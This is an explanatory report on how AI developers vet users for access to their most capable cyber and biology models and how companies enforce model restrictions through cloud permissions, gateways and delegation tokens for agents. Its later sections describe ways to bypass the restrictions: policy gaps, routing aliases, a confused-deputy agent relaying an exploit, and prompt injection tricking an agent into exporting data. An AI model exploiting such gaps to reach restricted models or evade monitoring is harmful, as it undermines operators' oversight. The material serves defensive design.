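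The answer fits the identity check for individuals much better than it fits the decision about Red. OpenAI's published factors include risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is a judgment of how useful the applicant is, which will usually favor a famous firm over an obscure one. Rejected individuals also have little basis for contesting a decision, because OpenAI states that its support staff can't override verification decisions or give details of the checks behind them. The company once removed some individual members' access because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. Published criteria protect an applicant only if the applicant can find out which one they failed and get mistakes corrected.

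The first members were mostly large American companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17, all headquartered in the United States, and eight of them were banks or asset managers. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for using its models, partly for teams with fewer resources, but teams without access can't use them. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security*, OpenAI was tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions.

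Approval can also affect a firm's sales. After Mondoo, a security vendor, joined Anthropic's program, it told buyers that the clearance was "an independent read on how a company actually operates". If customers believe this, a firm that Anthropic turns down could lose contracts as well as access to a model. The programs could end up licensing the security industry, though neither company designed its program to do so.

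### Vetting biologists

Biologists have had fewer ways to apply. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable would still block professional questions about biology and drug development. The company was working with the US government on an access program for Mythos-class models and had enrolled its first participants. In September, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the program as invitation-only. Bug hunters could apply to Anthropic without an invitation, though it could reject them.

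OpenAI has two programs for biology. One gives vetted organizations access to its general models for biological work. The other offers GPT-Rosalind, a specialized model for the life sciences. It has been available to eligible organizations worldwide since September 11, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), but OpenAI limits its academic plan to labs at US universities, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

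OpenAI relies more on the applicant's institution in biology than in security. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organization, and a research purpose that fits its mission. The terms also call for controls against misuse by insiders, including periodic reviews of who has access and a named person who watches for threats. The organization must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if use that breaks the terms harms a third party.

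This division of work is sensible because a university knows far more about its postdocs than OpenAI could learn from their passports, and the indemnity gives it a financial reason to be careful. But the system depends on institutions that have compliance staff. An independent scientist has nobody to sign for them, and a small company may not be able to accept the liability. The listed requirements also don't include the biosafety certificate that Wybitul proposed, so OpenAI relies on the institution's general standing rather than on evidence of training with dangerous pathogens.

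### Three applicants

Three invented cases show how the published rules work in practice.

Suppose two experienced testers left a large consultancy eight months ago and set up a penetration-testing firm, which companies pay to break into their systems and report how it did so. They want Red Team Access from Anthropic. They have no accreditation yet, and the flaws they discovered in their old jobs are credited to them personally, not to the new firm. Anthropic has alternative rules for smaller firms, which require public information about their services, two certified testers, a recent report or client reference, and a business registration at least one year old. The new firm meets all but the last requirement. The testers can have Defense Access in the meantime, but it doesn't cover the offensive work they sell. Even after they qualify for Red Team Access, they will need a second approval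 to work for clients. OpenAI would let them test systems with the owner's permission, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", which OpenAI directs to a separate partner program.

An established firm with a recent CVE credit would pass this stage easily, even if one of its testers sold exploits to criminals. The firm's background check would probably find a conviction but not an undiscovered crime. Certificates and published exploits don't help either, because they show competence, which makes a tester with bad intentions more dangerous. The requirements are useful for excluding amateurs and hastily invented companies, but they select for ability much more than for honesty.

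The second applicant is an independent bug hunter who lives on the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws. Anthropic treats independent bug hunting as internal use, so the hunter needs only Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw is real and could be available in two days. The hunter may also need a working exploit to persuade a company that the flaw is serious, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. OpenAI would offer Blue, with the limits already described, if the hunter had a paid plan and a hardware key and lived in an eligible region. OpenAI admits only adults, so a talented 17-year-old would not qualify.

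Neither company's published requirements for individuals at this level include proof of earlier security work, so a would-be extortionist with a genuine passport and a plausible description of bug hunting could meet them. Given such weak evidence, limiting individuals to the lower tier is reasonable. Anthropic could also let individuals earn more access, since a bug hunter with several years of confirmed reports on a public bug bounty site has a better record than many firms.

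The third applicant is the security team of a regional hospital. Defense Access was designed for such teams and has no default limit on users. But a hospital with old systems and a small budget may be unable to complete the attestation because it lacks the account security that Anthropic requires, and the requirements become stricter on December 15, 2026. The hospitals that most need help are therefore the least likely to qualify. Data retention may be another obstacle, since an analyst investigating a break-in could paste in logs that contain patients' details. If the hospital wants someone to test its network by attacking it, Anthropic's rules require it to use an outside firm, possibly the eight-month-old one, and that firm must apply for itself.

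If the hospital qualifies, Anthropic has checked the organization and the person who applied, but not the other employees. On a Team plan, access applies to every user in the organization, so a billing clerk would have the loosened safeguards too. On an Enterprise plan, the hospital can and should restrict access by role.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, so a legitimate team that was rejected by mistake can return with better documents. This also gives dishonest applicants more attempts, so reviewers ought to compare each new application with the earlier ones.

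### Does a verified identity predict safe use?

The identity check confirms that the applicant is the person on the passport. Wybitul's case for access controls also requires that people who pass be much less likely to cause harm. Comparing misuse rates for verified and unverified users would be the obvious test, but neither company's program rules include those rates.

Identity checks may deter some criminals and help investigators afterward, as Wybitul expects, but professional standing is not a reliable sign of good intentions. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that two American security professionals had pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort companies with ransomware. Both had real identities and had worked in the kind of job Defense Access is meant for. One had managed incident response for a security firm, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on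 behalf of victims.

As an example of good vetting, suppose 1,000 people apply and 10 of them intend harm. The reviewers reject nine of those 10, and wrongly reject 5 percent of the honest applicants. They admit one attacker and about 940 honest people, and turn away about 50 honest people. The share of attackers falls from 1 percent of applicants to about 0.1 percent of members. Vetting has therefore removed nine attackers if everyone had access before, but has given access to one if nobody did. Real error rates are unknown, so nobody can say how close either program comes to these figures.

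Banks have used KYC for decades, and the results are discouraging. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze well under 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. In a 2020 article, *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, Ronald Pol put the effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent and calculated that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. Both estimates depend on rough guesses about the total amount of criminal money. They also cover only the money authorities take, and leave out criminals who gave up or paid more to hide their money. Even so, deterrence would have to be very large to make up for such a low rate of interception.

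Identification often fails because the people who should check documents don't do it. For their 2012 study *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms across 182 countries, asking for help setting up a company. In nearly half of the replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. Anthropic and OpenAI will probably do better, because each has one contractor and one set of rules. The checks would be more likely to fail if they left the vetting to many cloud companies and resellers that earn money from each new customer.

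Monitoring is the main expense of KYC in banking, while Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs under $2. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions and found that in 2017 they spent about $2.4 billion and employed over 14,000 people on this kind of compliance. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the government over 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank that kept track, about 4 percent of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. If that rate held for all the banks, about two alerts in every thousand led to a follow-up. The institute wants lighter rules, so it had a motive to stress the waste.

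Model access differs from banking in ways that both help and hurt the developer. A bank sees amounts and account numbers, while a developer that retains data can read the whole request and the answer. The developer also has far fewer members to watch, at least in the upper tiers, so it can study each one. But criminals usually need to move money again after the first transfer, which gives other banks and the police more chances to freeze it. A customer has a working exploit as soon as the model writes it, and closing the account doesn't take it back. Banks also face fines if they neglect their checks, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI run these programs largely by choice. Cloud providers may have separate legal KYC duties.

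The hardest difference from banking is that a legitimate user's normal work can look suspicious. A bank can notice when a bakery starts receiving large transfers from abroad because it knows what a bakery's account normally looks like, but a penetration tester's normal work looks like an attack. Once Anthropic has approved a tester for exploit development, a request for an exploit is no longer a warning sign. Whether the work is a crime depends on whether the owner of the target system agreed to the test, and that agreement is made outside the conversation. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone authorizes each test, but only once, when they apply. A developer could learn more by asking members to register each authorized target before they start, then checking whether the model is working on anything else.

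## Enforcing the rule in cloud accounts

Once a developer has approved an organization, the organization has to decide which of its employees and programs may use the model. Most companies do this in the cloud account they buy the model through, because it already has a permission system for databases and servers. Such a system can give each engineer different permissions. But the rules offer little protection against the account's owner, who writes them.

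### How AWS decides a request

Amazon's permission system checks the principal, action, resource and any conditions of each request. The principal is often a role, which is a set of permissions that several people or programs can take on. Conditions are other facts about the request, such as the network it came from. When an engineer sends a prompt to Claude Opus 5.5 on Bedrock, the principal is the engineer's role, the action is `InvokeModel`, and the resource is the model.

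According to AWS (2025), its system first checks whether any policy that applies to a request denies it. A single denial is enough to refuse the request, even if other policies allow it. If no policy denies the request, the system looks for rules that allow it and refuses the request if it finds none. The exception is the account's root user, who has full access by default.

A company with many AWS accounts can also set rules for all of them at once with AWS's service control policies. *Policy evaluation logic*, from AWS, explains that these policies limit permissions but don't grant them, so an employee can do only what both the limit and the employee's own policies allow. A central security team can therefore ban a model across the company's accounts, and a local administrator can't undo the ban. However, Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* points out that the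 limit doesn't apply to the management account, from which the central team runs the organization. A company should keep ordinary work out of that account and write separate rules for it.

Customers can't attach a policy to a Bedrock model itself, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock works with IAM*. They have to set the rules on callers and their accounts instead, so an auditor who wants to know who can call a restricted model has to check the permissions of every role.

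### Different clouds check at different moments

Bedrock checks every call, but it no longer requires administrators to enable each model on a settings page before anyone in the account can call it. AWS announced this change in *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*. Bedrock now makes the models it hosts in a Region (a geographic group of data centers) available automatically, and customers rely on their policies to restrict them. This saves most customers time, but it also lets a role with broad permissions call a new model on the day it comes out, unless the model has a further requirement. For example, Anthropic's models require customers to submit a form before first use, though one form from the management account covers every account below it.

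Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* states that a list of allowed models applies to everyone in a project and can't be set per user. A company that wants to give a model only to its security team therefore has to put the team in a separate project. Administrators can separately allow or deny sending prompts to a model, training it further, and deploying it. They must list each model individually, up to a limit of 500 entries. If nobody sets a policy, Google allows everything. A project's administrator can override a ban in a parent policy by setting the project's policy to replace those of its parents, so the company needs to limit who can edit project policies. The list doesn't cover models that the company has registered itself, which could include an open-weight model downloaded elsewhere.

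In Microsoft Azure, a developer has to deploy a model before anyone can call it, and a built-in policy checks the model during deployment. The administrator lists approved publishers and model identifiers, and Microsoft advises waiting at least 15 minutes for the policy to take effect. The administrator can also set the policy to report violations without blocking them, which is useful for a trial but easy to leave on by mistake. If a company bans a model that its staff have already deployed, Azure can take a day to mark the deployment as noncompliant, and somebody then has to delete it.

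These differences matter most when a company has to stop using a model quickly, as many did in June. On AWS, the central team can add one rule that blocks later calls to the model in every member account. On Azure, a new policy blocks only new deployments, so the team also has to find and remove existing ones.

### Company gateways

A company that buys models from several providers can avoid maintaining separate rules for each by running a gateway, a program that receives all of its employees' requests and passes them on. The gateway holds the providers' credentials and issues its own keys to teams, with a list of permitted models for each key. In LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, an administrator can set this list when creating the key. If someone uses the key to request any other model, the gateway rejects the request before it leaves the company.

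A gateway can enforce the rule only if employees can't bypass it, so the company has to deny direct model calls from every identity except the gateway's role. It also has to protect the gateway, since an attacker who broke into it would have every provider's credentials. The cloud platform's records show the gateway as the caller for every request sent through it, so only the gateway's own records can connect a prompt to an engineer.

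Some gateways also choose the model. An employee may request "best" or "cheapest", and the administrator or a program decides which model that means. Microsoft sells such a router, and *Govern model router deployments with Azure Policy* explains how it applies the company's approved list. A developer setting up the router can see unapproved models but can't select them, and Azure rejects a setup request that includes one. If an existing router includes a newly banned model, Azure only flags the router on the compliance dashboard, as it does with other deployments.

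### A worked example

Suppose a bank uses two models on Bedrock, here called Standard and Advanced. Software developers may use Standard. The security team may also use Advanced, but only from the bank's own network. Platform engineers keep the bank's cloud systems running, and the bank has given them permission to do anything in the account so that they can fix whatever breaks. In plain notation, the rules are:

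```
Rules attached to each role
  ALLOW  Developer   call         Standard
  ALLOW  Security    call         Standard
  ALLOW  Security    call         Advanced   IF on the bank's network
  ALLOW  Platform    any action   any resource

Rules for the whole organization
  DENY   everyone                   call   any model EXCEPT Standard, Advanced
  DENY   everyone EXCEPT Security   call   Advanced
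```

(AWS also refuses a request if no organization policy allows it. The example assumes that the bank has kept a general policy that allows everything else.)

One night a third model, Next, appears on Bedrock. It is more capable than Advanced, and nobody at the bank has heard of it. The table shows the outcomes of eight requests made the next morning. The first column of outcomes uses the rules above, which include an allow list of two approved models. The next column shows what would happen if the bank had used a deny list containing only Advanced instead of the allow list.

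| Request | Allow list | Deny list only | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer calls Standard | Allowed | Allowed | The developer's role permits it |
| Developer calls Advanced | Refused | Refused | The organization denies Advanced to all but Security |
| Security calls Advanced from the office | Allowed | Allowed | The role permits it and the condition holds |
| Security calls Advanced from a hotel | Refused | Refused | The condition fails, so nothing allows the call |
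| Platform calls Standard | Allowed | Allowed | The role permits everything |
| Platform calls Advanced | Refused | Refused | The organization's denial overrides the role's permission |
| Developer calls Next | Refused | Refused | The developer's role permits only Standard |
| Platform calls Next | Refused | **Allowed** | Only the allow list denies a model that nobody has named |

The two designs differ only for the platform engineer who calls Next. A developer can't call it under either design, because the bank gave developers one named model. A deny list is therefore dangerous when combined with broad permissions, which are common. One AWS sample policy allows every Bedrock action on every resource, and then denies all models except the approved ones. Without that denial, anyone with the policy could call Next.

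An engineer who can't work because of a mistake in the bank's allow list will complain, but nobody has a reason to report a call that succeeds because of a mistake in a deny list. AWS also advises against listing blocked models because customers would have to update the policy every time a new model came out.

The allow list also blocks new models that are cheaper or safer than the old ones. If approval takes two months, some engineers will meanwhile use personal accounts, where the bank can't see their work. A bank that adopts an allow list should appoint someone to review new models within days.

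Administrators can also make an allow list too broad. A sample in AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* uses a wildcard, a symbol that matches any name, to permit every model from Amazon and Anthropic. A bank that copied this sample in November 2025 would have had Fable 5 on its approved list on June 9, 2026, although nobody there had considered the model. Fable's data retention requirement would probably have prevented its use, but a new model without such a requirement would have been available immediately.

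### Common failures and what the logs show

AWS's CloudTrail service records who called which function and when. It should not contain prompts. Bedrock saves those for the customer only if the customer turns on a separate log, which is off by default. Refusals are easy to diagnose from the error message. According to AWS re:Post's *How do I troubleshoot InvokeModel API errors in Amazon Bedrock?*, the message can name the role, the action and the kind of policy that denied the call. The failures below are harder to find because they mostly produce successful calls.

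If a wildcard is too broad, it allows calls to models that aren't on the approved list, and these appear in the records as ordinary calls. An administrator can find them by comparing the model names in a month of records with the list. Wildcards can also match unrelated permissions. AWS gives an example from Claude Platform on AWS, a service that Anthropic operates and customers buy through their AWS accounts. A rule written for actions ending in "File" also covers the actions for creating and changing user profiles, because "Profile" ends in the same four letters.

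A rule that denies access to a model can miss some of the ways to call it. The sample denial in AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* covers ordinary calls, streamed calls and batch jobs, but some of AWS's other samples leave out batch jobs. Bedrock also has a newer endpoint whose permissions have the prefix `bedrock-mantle`, so a rule that denies every action beginning with `bedrock:` doesn't cover it. In the worked example, "call" has to include calls through both endpoints, or a platform engineer could reach Next through the newer one. A reviewer should search the logs for `CreateInference`, the newer endpoint's action, as well as `InvokeModel`.

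**Routing profiles and aliases.** A Bedrock inference profile can spread requests over several Regions or track one team's spending. The caller gives the profile's identifier in place of the model's name. A well-written ban still works, because the profile calls the underlying model and a denial of that model applies to those calls too, as AWS re:Post's *Enforce Amazon Bedrock usage through tagged application inference profiles using SCPs* explains. The more common complaint is that bans block too much. If a company forbids the use of certain Regions, its approved models may stop working because the profile sends some requests there. One of the fixes in AWS re:Post's *How do I resolve the "AccessDeniedException" error* exempts calls made through profiles. That is reasonable in a rule about Regions, but if an administrator copies the exemption into a rule about models, employees can use a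 profile to reach a banned model. The log may then show the profile's identifier instead of the model's name, so a search for the banned name finds nothing. Gateway aliases can also hide the model's name. If an administrator points "best" at a new model, the gateway's log may still show "best", and the reviewer has to check the provider's records or bill to see which model answered.

An engineer who pastes the bank's code into a personal chatbot subscription makes no request to the bank's cloud account, so CloudTrail has no record of it. The bank might see traffic to the chatbot's website in its network logs, or find the subscription in an expense claim. Somebody on the bank's network can also call Bedrock with credentials from an outside AWS account, where the bank's organization-wide rules don't apply. AWS notes that only the policy on the network connection applies in this case, and that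 policy works only if the bank forces traffic through the connection.

**Long-lived keys.** A key that never expires works for a former employee, or for anyone who finds it in an old file. The logs list each call under the key's owner, so a reviewer has to look for signs of misuse such as a new network address, a new Region, or heavy use at three in the morning. Each cloud offers a way to avoid such keys. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes a policy that stops people from creating one type of Bedrock key or using existing ones. Microsoft has a policy that turns off keys for its AI services, so people and programs have to sign in through Entra ID, its identity service. Callers who use a key on Claude Platform on AWS need a separate permission. An administrator can withhold it, but AWS includes it in four of its five ready-made policies for the platform, even the read-only one.

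Claude Platform on AWS has two other gaps. AWS classifies prompts as "data events", which CloudTrail doesn't record unless the customer turns on logging for them. Employees with the right permission can also open Anthropic's own console from AWS, and AWS warns that CloudTrail doesn't record what they do inside it. A console session lasts up to 12 hours and can outlast the credentials that started it. A company that dismisses an engineer should therefore check Anthropic's audit logs as well as its own.

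### Linking a verified organization to its accounts

Unlike the bank, Anthropic has to know which AWS accounts belong to a member before it can loosen the safeguards for that member on AWS. It has verified an organization with a legal name and a registration number, but a cloud platform identifies customers by account number.

Anthropic asks the member to prove control of the account. For AWS, an administrator signs in to Anthropic's verification site, enters the 12-digit account number, and uses a link or command from the site to create a role in that account. Anthropic then checks that the role exists. Someone who knew only the account number couldn't create it. For Google Cloud, the administrator enters a project ID and runs a command. For Azure, the administrator first deploys a Claude model, then enters two identifiers and runs commands. A member can link up to 10 AWS accounts or Google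 projects. Mythos becomes available about five business days after approval, and customers with an Anthropic contract also have to accept an offer in the cloud company's marketplace.

Linking shows that the applicant controls the account, but not who else does. The member still has to assign its access tier to the right people. Members who buy directly from Anthropic's developer console assign the tier to a workspace, a separate area with its own users and keys. It can't be the default workspace, where access would be easiest to grant by accident. Enterprise customers assign the tier to a custom role. Anthropic advises members with several tiers to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account, and to give most employees no tier.

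Anthropic limits the number of users in the two upper tiers, and every administrator of the organization counts toward the limit. If a member with 75 seats adds a 76th user, all of its workspaces lose the program's access until someone removes a user. Members therefore have a good reason to keep their list of administrators short, since one careless addition could leave the whole red team without its tools for a weekend.

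Anthropic's console has a list of users for each workspace. According to AWS, Claude Platform on AWS has no such list, and administrators use IAM policies to decide who may enter a workspace. These policies cover a workspace and an action, such as sending a prompt, but not a particular model, according to AWS's *IAM policies*, so the bank's allow list from the worked example has no direct equivalent there. Anthropic's October instructions added that an approved tier applied to every workspace in a linked account. A company that follows them should put its red team in a separate AWS account, or developers in other workspaces will have the same loosened safeguards.

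### The end of static keys

Until December 15, 2026, members with Defense Access may use API keys that expire within seven days. After that, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for this tier. Anthropic is less clear about the upper tiers. It mentions replacing keys every seven days in its application requirements for Red Team Access, but its setup instructions require members to turn keys off. Turning keys off is the safer choice, since the console won't activate a workspace that doesn't meet its requirements.

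Anthropic recommends replacing stored keys with workload identity federation. A program that scans the bank's code each night normally has a key in its settings, and anyone who copies the key can use it elsewhere. Under federation, the program has no stored key. The cloud platform that runs it issues a signed statement identifying the program. The program presents this statement to the model's provider, which checks the signature, compares the program's identity with a list the customer has set up, and returns a credential that soon expires. The program repeats the exchange when it needs a new credential.

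This protects well against the most common accident, publishing a key along with some code, because there is no lasting key to publish. It doesn't help if an attacker takes over the machine where the scanner runs, since the attacker can request new credentials just as the scanner does. Somebody also has to set up the trust between the two systems and rewrite every script that expects a key, which is easy for a bank but may be difficult for the small hospital that the tier was also meant to serve. A seven-day key already limits how long a thief can use it, so the added benefit is largest for members who would automate the weekly replacement badly, for example by storing each new key in the same exposed file.

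### Why retention limits access through third parties

A developer can filter each request as it arrives without storing anything. Anthropic argues that this is no longer enough. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. Each looks like a single odd request, and only someone who can see them together will recognize the attack. Similarly, requests made with stolen credentials may look normal until someone compares them with the customer's usual activity.

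In June, Anthropic therefore began to require that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of the same class, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the requirement applies on every platform that offers them. After 30 days, the prompts and answers are deleted unless a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can when, for example, an automated system flags something. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

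The requirement caused the most trouble on Bedrock, which many companies had chosen because the developers of the models never saw their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock at first had to agree to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that Amazon had been a neutral broker and was now "a passthrough". AWS now keeps the data itself and doesn't share it with Anthropic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that automated systems check all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1, and that AWS employees may review the traffic those systems flag. For most OpenAI models, Bedrock retains only the traffic that a classifier has flagged.

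The new arrangement is better for customers' privacy but makes it harder to connect misuse across platforms. If an attacker uses one stolen account on Bedrock and another on Anthropic's own service, each company sees only half of the pattern. Customers can also buy the same models through Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic says it processes the prompts and answers on that service, while AWS handles billing and identity. Different companies can therefore read the flagged prompts of two AWS customers who use the same model.

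Anthropic has also limited its verification program on Bedrock because, it says, Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the program requires by default. This seems to conflict with AWS's documentation, which describes human review by AWS as a condition of using Fable. The program may need a different kind of review, perhaps by someone who knows what each tier permits, but neither company explains the discrepancy. On Google's Agent Platform, by contrast, a member can join by turning on data sharing with Anthropic for each model it uses.

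For now, Anthropic admits Bedrock customers to the program only if they have an exemption from data retention. Oddly, a customer who accepts 30 days of storage can't get the loosened safeguards, while a customer whose prompts nobody stores can. This makes sense only if Anthropic trusts the exempt customers for other reasons, such as their size, their regulators or a long relationship. Anthropic's knowledge of these customers has then replaced part of the monitoring, although Anthropic says its filters still check every request as it arrives.

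Anthropic plans to replace these exemptions with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can store prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of this data for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any warnings to the customer, whose employees investigate. No Anthropic employee has to read the data, which matters to a bank whose files contain privileged legal advice or unpublished financial results. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar option a month earlier.

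This design is good against thieves and dishonest employees, because the customer wants to catch them and knows better than Anthropic whether an engineer had a reason to write an exploit. It is weak against a dishonest customer, who would receive the warnings about its own conduct. Anthropic reduces this risk by choosing who is eligible, and so far it has worked mostly with large, regulated companies. If it extends the system to small firms it knows less well, it will need a way to learn about serious warnings that a customer ignores.

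In early December, Anthropic still described the system as not yet generally available, and AWS says the exemption on Bedrock runs only through December 31. If the system isn't available by then and AWS doesn't extend the exemption, banks that can't accept retention by AWS will have to stop using Fable on Bedrock in January.

### The account holder

IAM restricts the account holder's own staff and programs, but it provides no check on the account holder. Suppose an extortion gang opens a cloud account in the name of a security consultancy. Its administrator could copy the bank's rules, with an allow list, short-lived credentials and a separate role for the most capable model, and then give that role to the gang's best hacker. Every request would pass the permission checks because the gang set the permissions, and an auditor would find policies like those of a well-run company. The cloud company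 or the model's developer could still catch the gang by vetting its application or reading its requests to the model.

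## When the caller is a software agent

The bank's rules assumed that a person decides which model to call. An agent is a program in which a model chooses the next steps, such as reading files, using tools or passing part of the work to another model. Suppose a developer asks an agent running on Sonnet to repair a failing payment service. The fault turns out to be difficult, so the agent sends that part of the work to a stronger model. The developer didn't pick the stronger model and may never learn that the agent used it.

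Cloud permission systems already handle programs such as the bank's nightly scanner, which does the same thing every night, so an administrator can write its permissions in advance. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, explain why this is harder for agents. The user states a goal, the agent picks the operations as it learns more, and permission for one way of reaching the goal may not cover another. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service, but sending them discloses them to somebody else. An agent that picks a model faces the same choice, because each call uses the model's abilities and gives it data.

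An agent also works on someone's behalf, so its own permissions and that person's both matter. It may run for hours, outlast the approval it started with, and start other agents. It may also hold several credentials, perhaps one for the code repository and another for the cloud account, and try each until one works.

### Delegation and the overlap rule

Delegation means giving an agent some of a person's authority so that it can do a task for that person. Zhou and Zhang describe a task grant as part of the user's authority, passed on under stated conditions and within the limits of the organization's policy. Users can pass on only authority they have, and they rarely need to pass on all of it.

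The safe rule is that an agent may call a model only if the user, the agent and the task all permit it. In set notation, where ∩ means "what the sets have in common", the permitted models are:

R = U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose the user may call Opus and Sonnet, the agent may call Opus and Mythos, and the task allows all three:

U = {Opus, Sonnet}
A = {Opus, Mythos}
T = {Opus, Sonnet, Mythos}
R = {Opus}

Mythos drops out because the user has no access to it. Sonnet drops out because the agent has none, perhaps because the bank tested the agent only with the other two models. The task removes nothing here, but a task that involved customer records might have permitted only Sonnet, and then R would have been empty. The agent would have to stop and ask. Other rules give worse results:

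| What the service checks | Models the agent can call | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's rights | Opus, Sonnet | The agent uses a model that nobody approved for it |
| Only the agent's rights | Opus, Mythos | The user gets answers from a model they may not call |
| Whether either one has the right | Opus, Sonnet, Mythos | Both |
| The overlap | Opus | The agent may be unable to finish |

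The rule extends to agents that start other agents. Each new agent can call only the models that its parent's rights, its own approval and its own smaller task all allow, so it never has more rights than its parent. If the agent above starts a helper that is approved for Opus and Mythos, the helper can still call only Opus.

The overlap doesn't limit the number of requests, however. A thousand helpers that may each call Opus can send a thousand times as many requests as one, and if each checks the budget separately, they can all spend the same remaining dollar. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking what people and agents may do for an organization, prevents this by reserving capacity from a shared total before issuing a single-use credential. A company that limits how much its staff use a restricted model needs something similar for agents.

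Some useful services break the overlap rule on purpose. For example, in the managed services that Anthropic approves separately, a client gets a report from a model it may not call. Any other exception should also be decided on and recorded, rather than result from how an engineer happened to configure an agent. The bank also needs to decide whose rights apply to scheduled jobs, because no user is present when they run. It can name an owner for each job and use the owner's rights as U, but it has to update the job when the owner changes teams.

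Permissions can also change while an agent is running. If the bank withdraws a developer's access to Opus at two o'clock, an agent that the developer started at nine may still be working, along with any helpers. Checking permissions only at the start would let them all continue, so the gate has to check each call. The bank also needs a rule for helpers that several people share. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that keeps a shared agent available while at least one independent line of authorization to it remains valid. Under such a rule, removing one developer wouldn't stop an agent that a colleague also uses.

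### The confused deputy

Suppose the bank puts a coding agent in a chat channel that all its engineers use. The security team set it up, so it runs under a role that may call Mythos. A developer without access to Mythos asks the agent to write a working exploit for a flaw in an open-source library. The agent sends the request to Mythos, the cloud platform allows the call because the agent's role is approved, and the agent posts the exploit in the channel. The bank's organization-wide rule denies Mythos to everyone outside the security team, but it does not block this request because the platform treats the agent as part of that team.

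Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* gives an example in which Alice may read only her own files, but the server behind her assistant can read everyone's. An attacker who tricks the server into using its own credentials can reach files that are closed to Alice. One such trick is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. The bank's developer didn't need a trick, because an agent that chooses its own model can become a confused deputy after an ordinary request.

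The problem is worse if the shared agent itself runs on Mythos. Every message to the agent then goes to Mythos, so a gate has no separate call to block. The bank should keep such an agent out of any channel that includes people without access.

If the agent used the developer's own credentials, the cloud platform would check the developer's rights and refuse access to Mythos. But the agent would also gain all the developer's other permissions, and the records would attribute its actions to the developer. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes an agent that holds an employee's token (a digital pass that a service accepts as proof of permission). A web page tricks the agent into exporting a customer list at two in the morning, and the logs show a legitimate export by the employee.

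### Tokens that name two parties

Delegation needs a token that names both the person and the program. A standard for this has existed since January 2020. It is RFC 8693, part of OAuth, the family of standards that lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another without sharing a password. Darinor explains that such a token has a `sub` field for the person who delegated and an `act` field for the actor. At the bank, it could work like this:

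1. The developer signs in, and the agent receives proof of the sign-in.
2. The agent presents this proof, together with its own credential, to the authorization server, which issues the bank's tokens.
3. The server returns a new token that names both of them, works at one service, and soon expires.
4. The agent sends the token with its request to the bank's gateway. The gateway looks up both names, works out the overlap, and refuses the call to Mythos.

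In plain notation, the token might contain:

```
sub      developer-17      the person who delegated
act      coding-agent      the program acting for that person
aud      model-gateway     the only service that should accept it
scope    call Opus         what the task permits
exp      10 minutes        when it stops working
```

The token prevents the confused deputy problem only if the gateway checks both names. A gateway that checks only `act` would still give the developer access to Mythos. As with employees, the gateway also has to be the agent's only route to Mythos.

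Access is harder to control when one agent calls another. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors, but requires services to base their decisions only on the person and the current actor. If agent A may not call Mythos but starts agent B, which may, a service that follows the standard won't refuse B's call because of A's restriction. The authorization server therefore has to narrow the token's scope each time one agent hands work to another. Zhou and Zhang cover several designs that enforce this with cryptography, so that whoever holds a token can remove permissions from it but not add any. The initial scope can still be wrong, since in some of these designs a model chooses it by matching it to the task.

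No token controls what happens to an answer. If a security engineer who does have access asks for the same exploit in the same channel, the overlap includes Mythos, the gateway allows the call, and every developer in the channel can read the answer. The agent might also save the answer and reuse it the next day for a developer who asks something similar. That request would never reach the gateway, because the agent wouldn't need to call Mythos.

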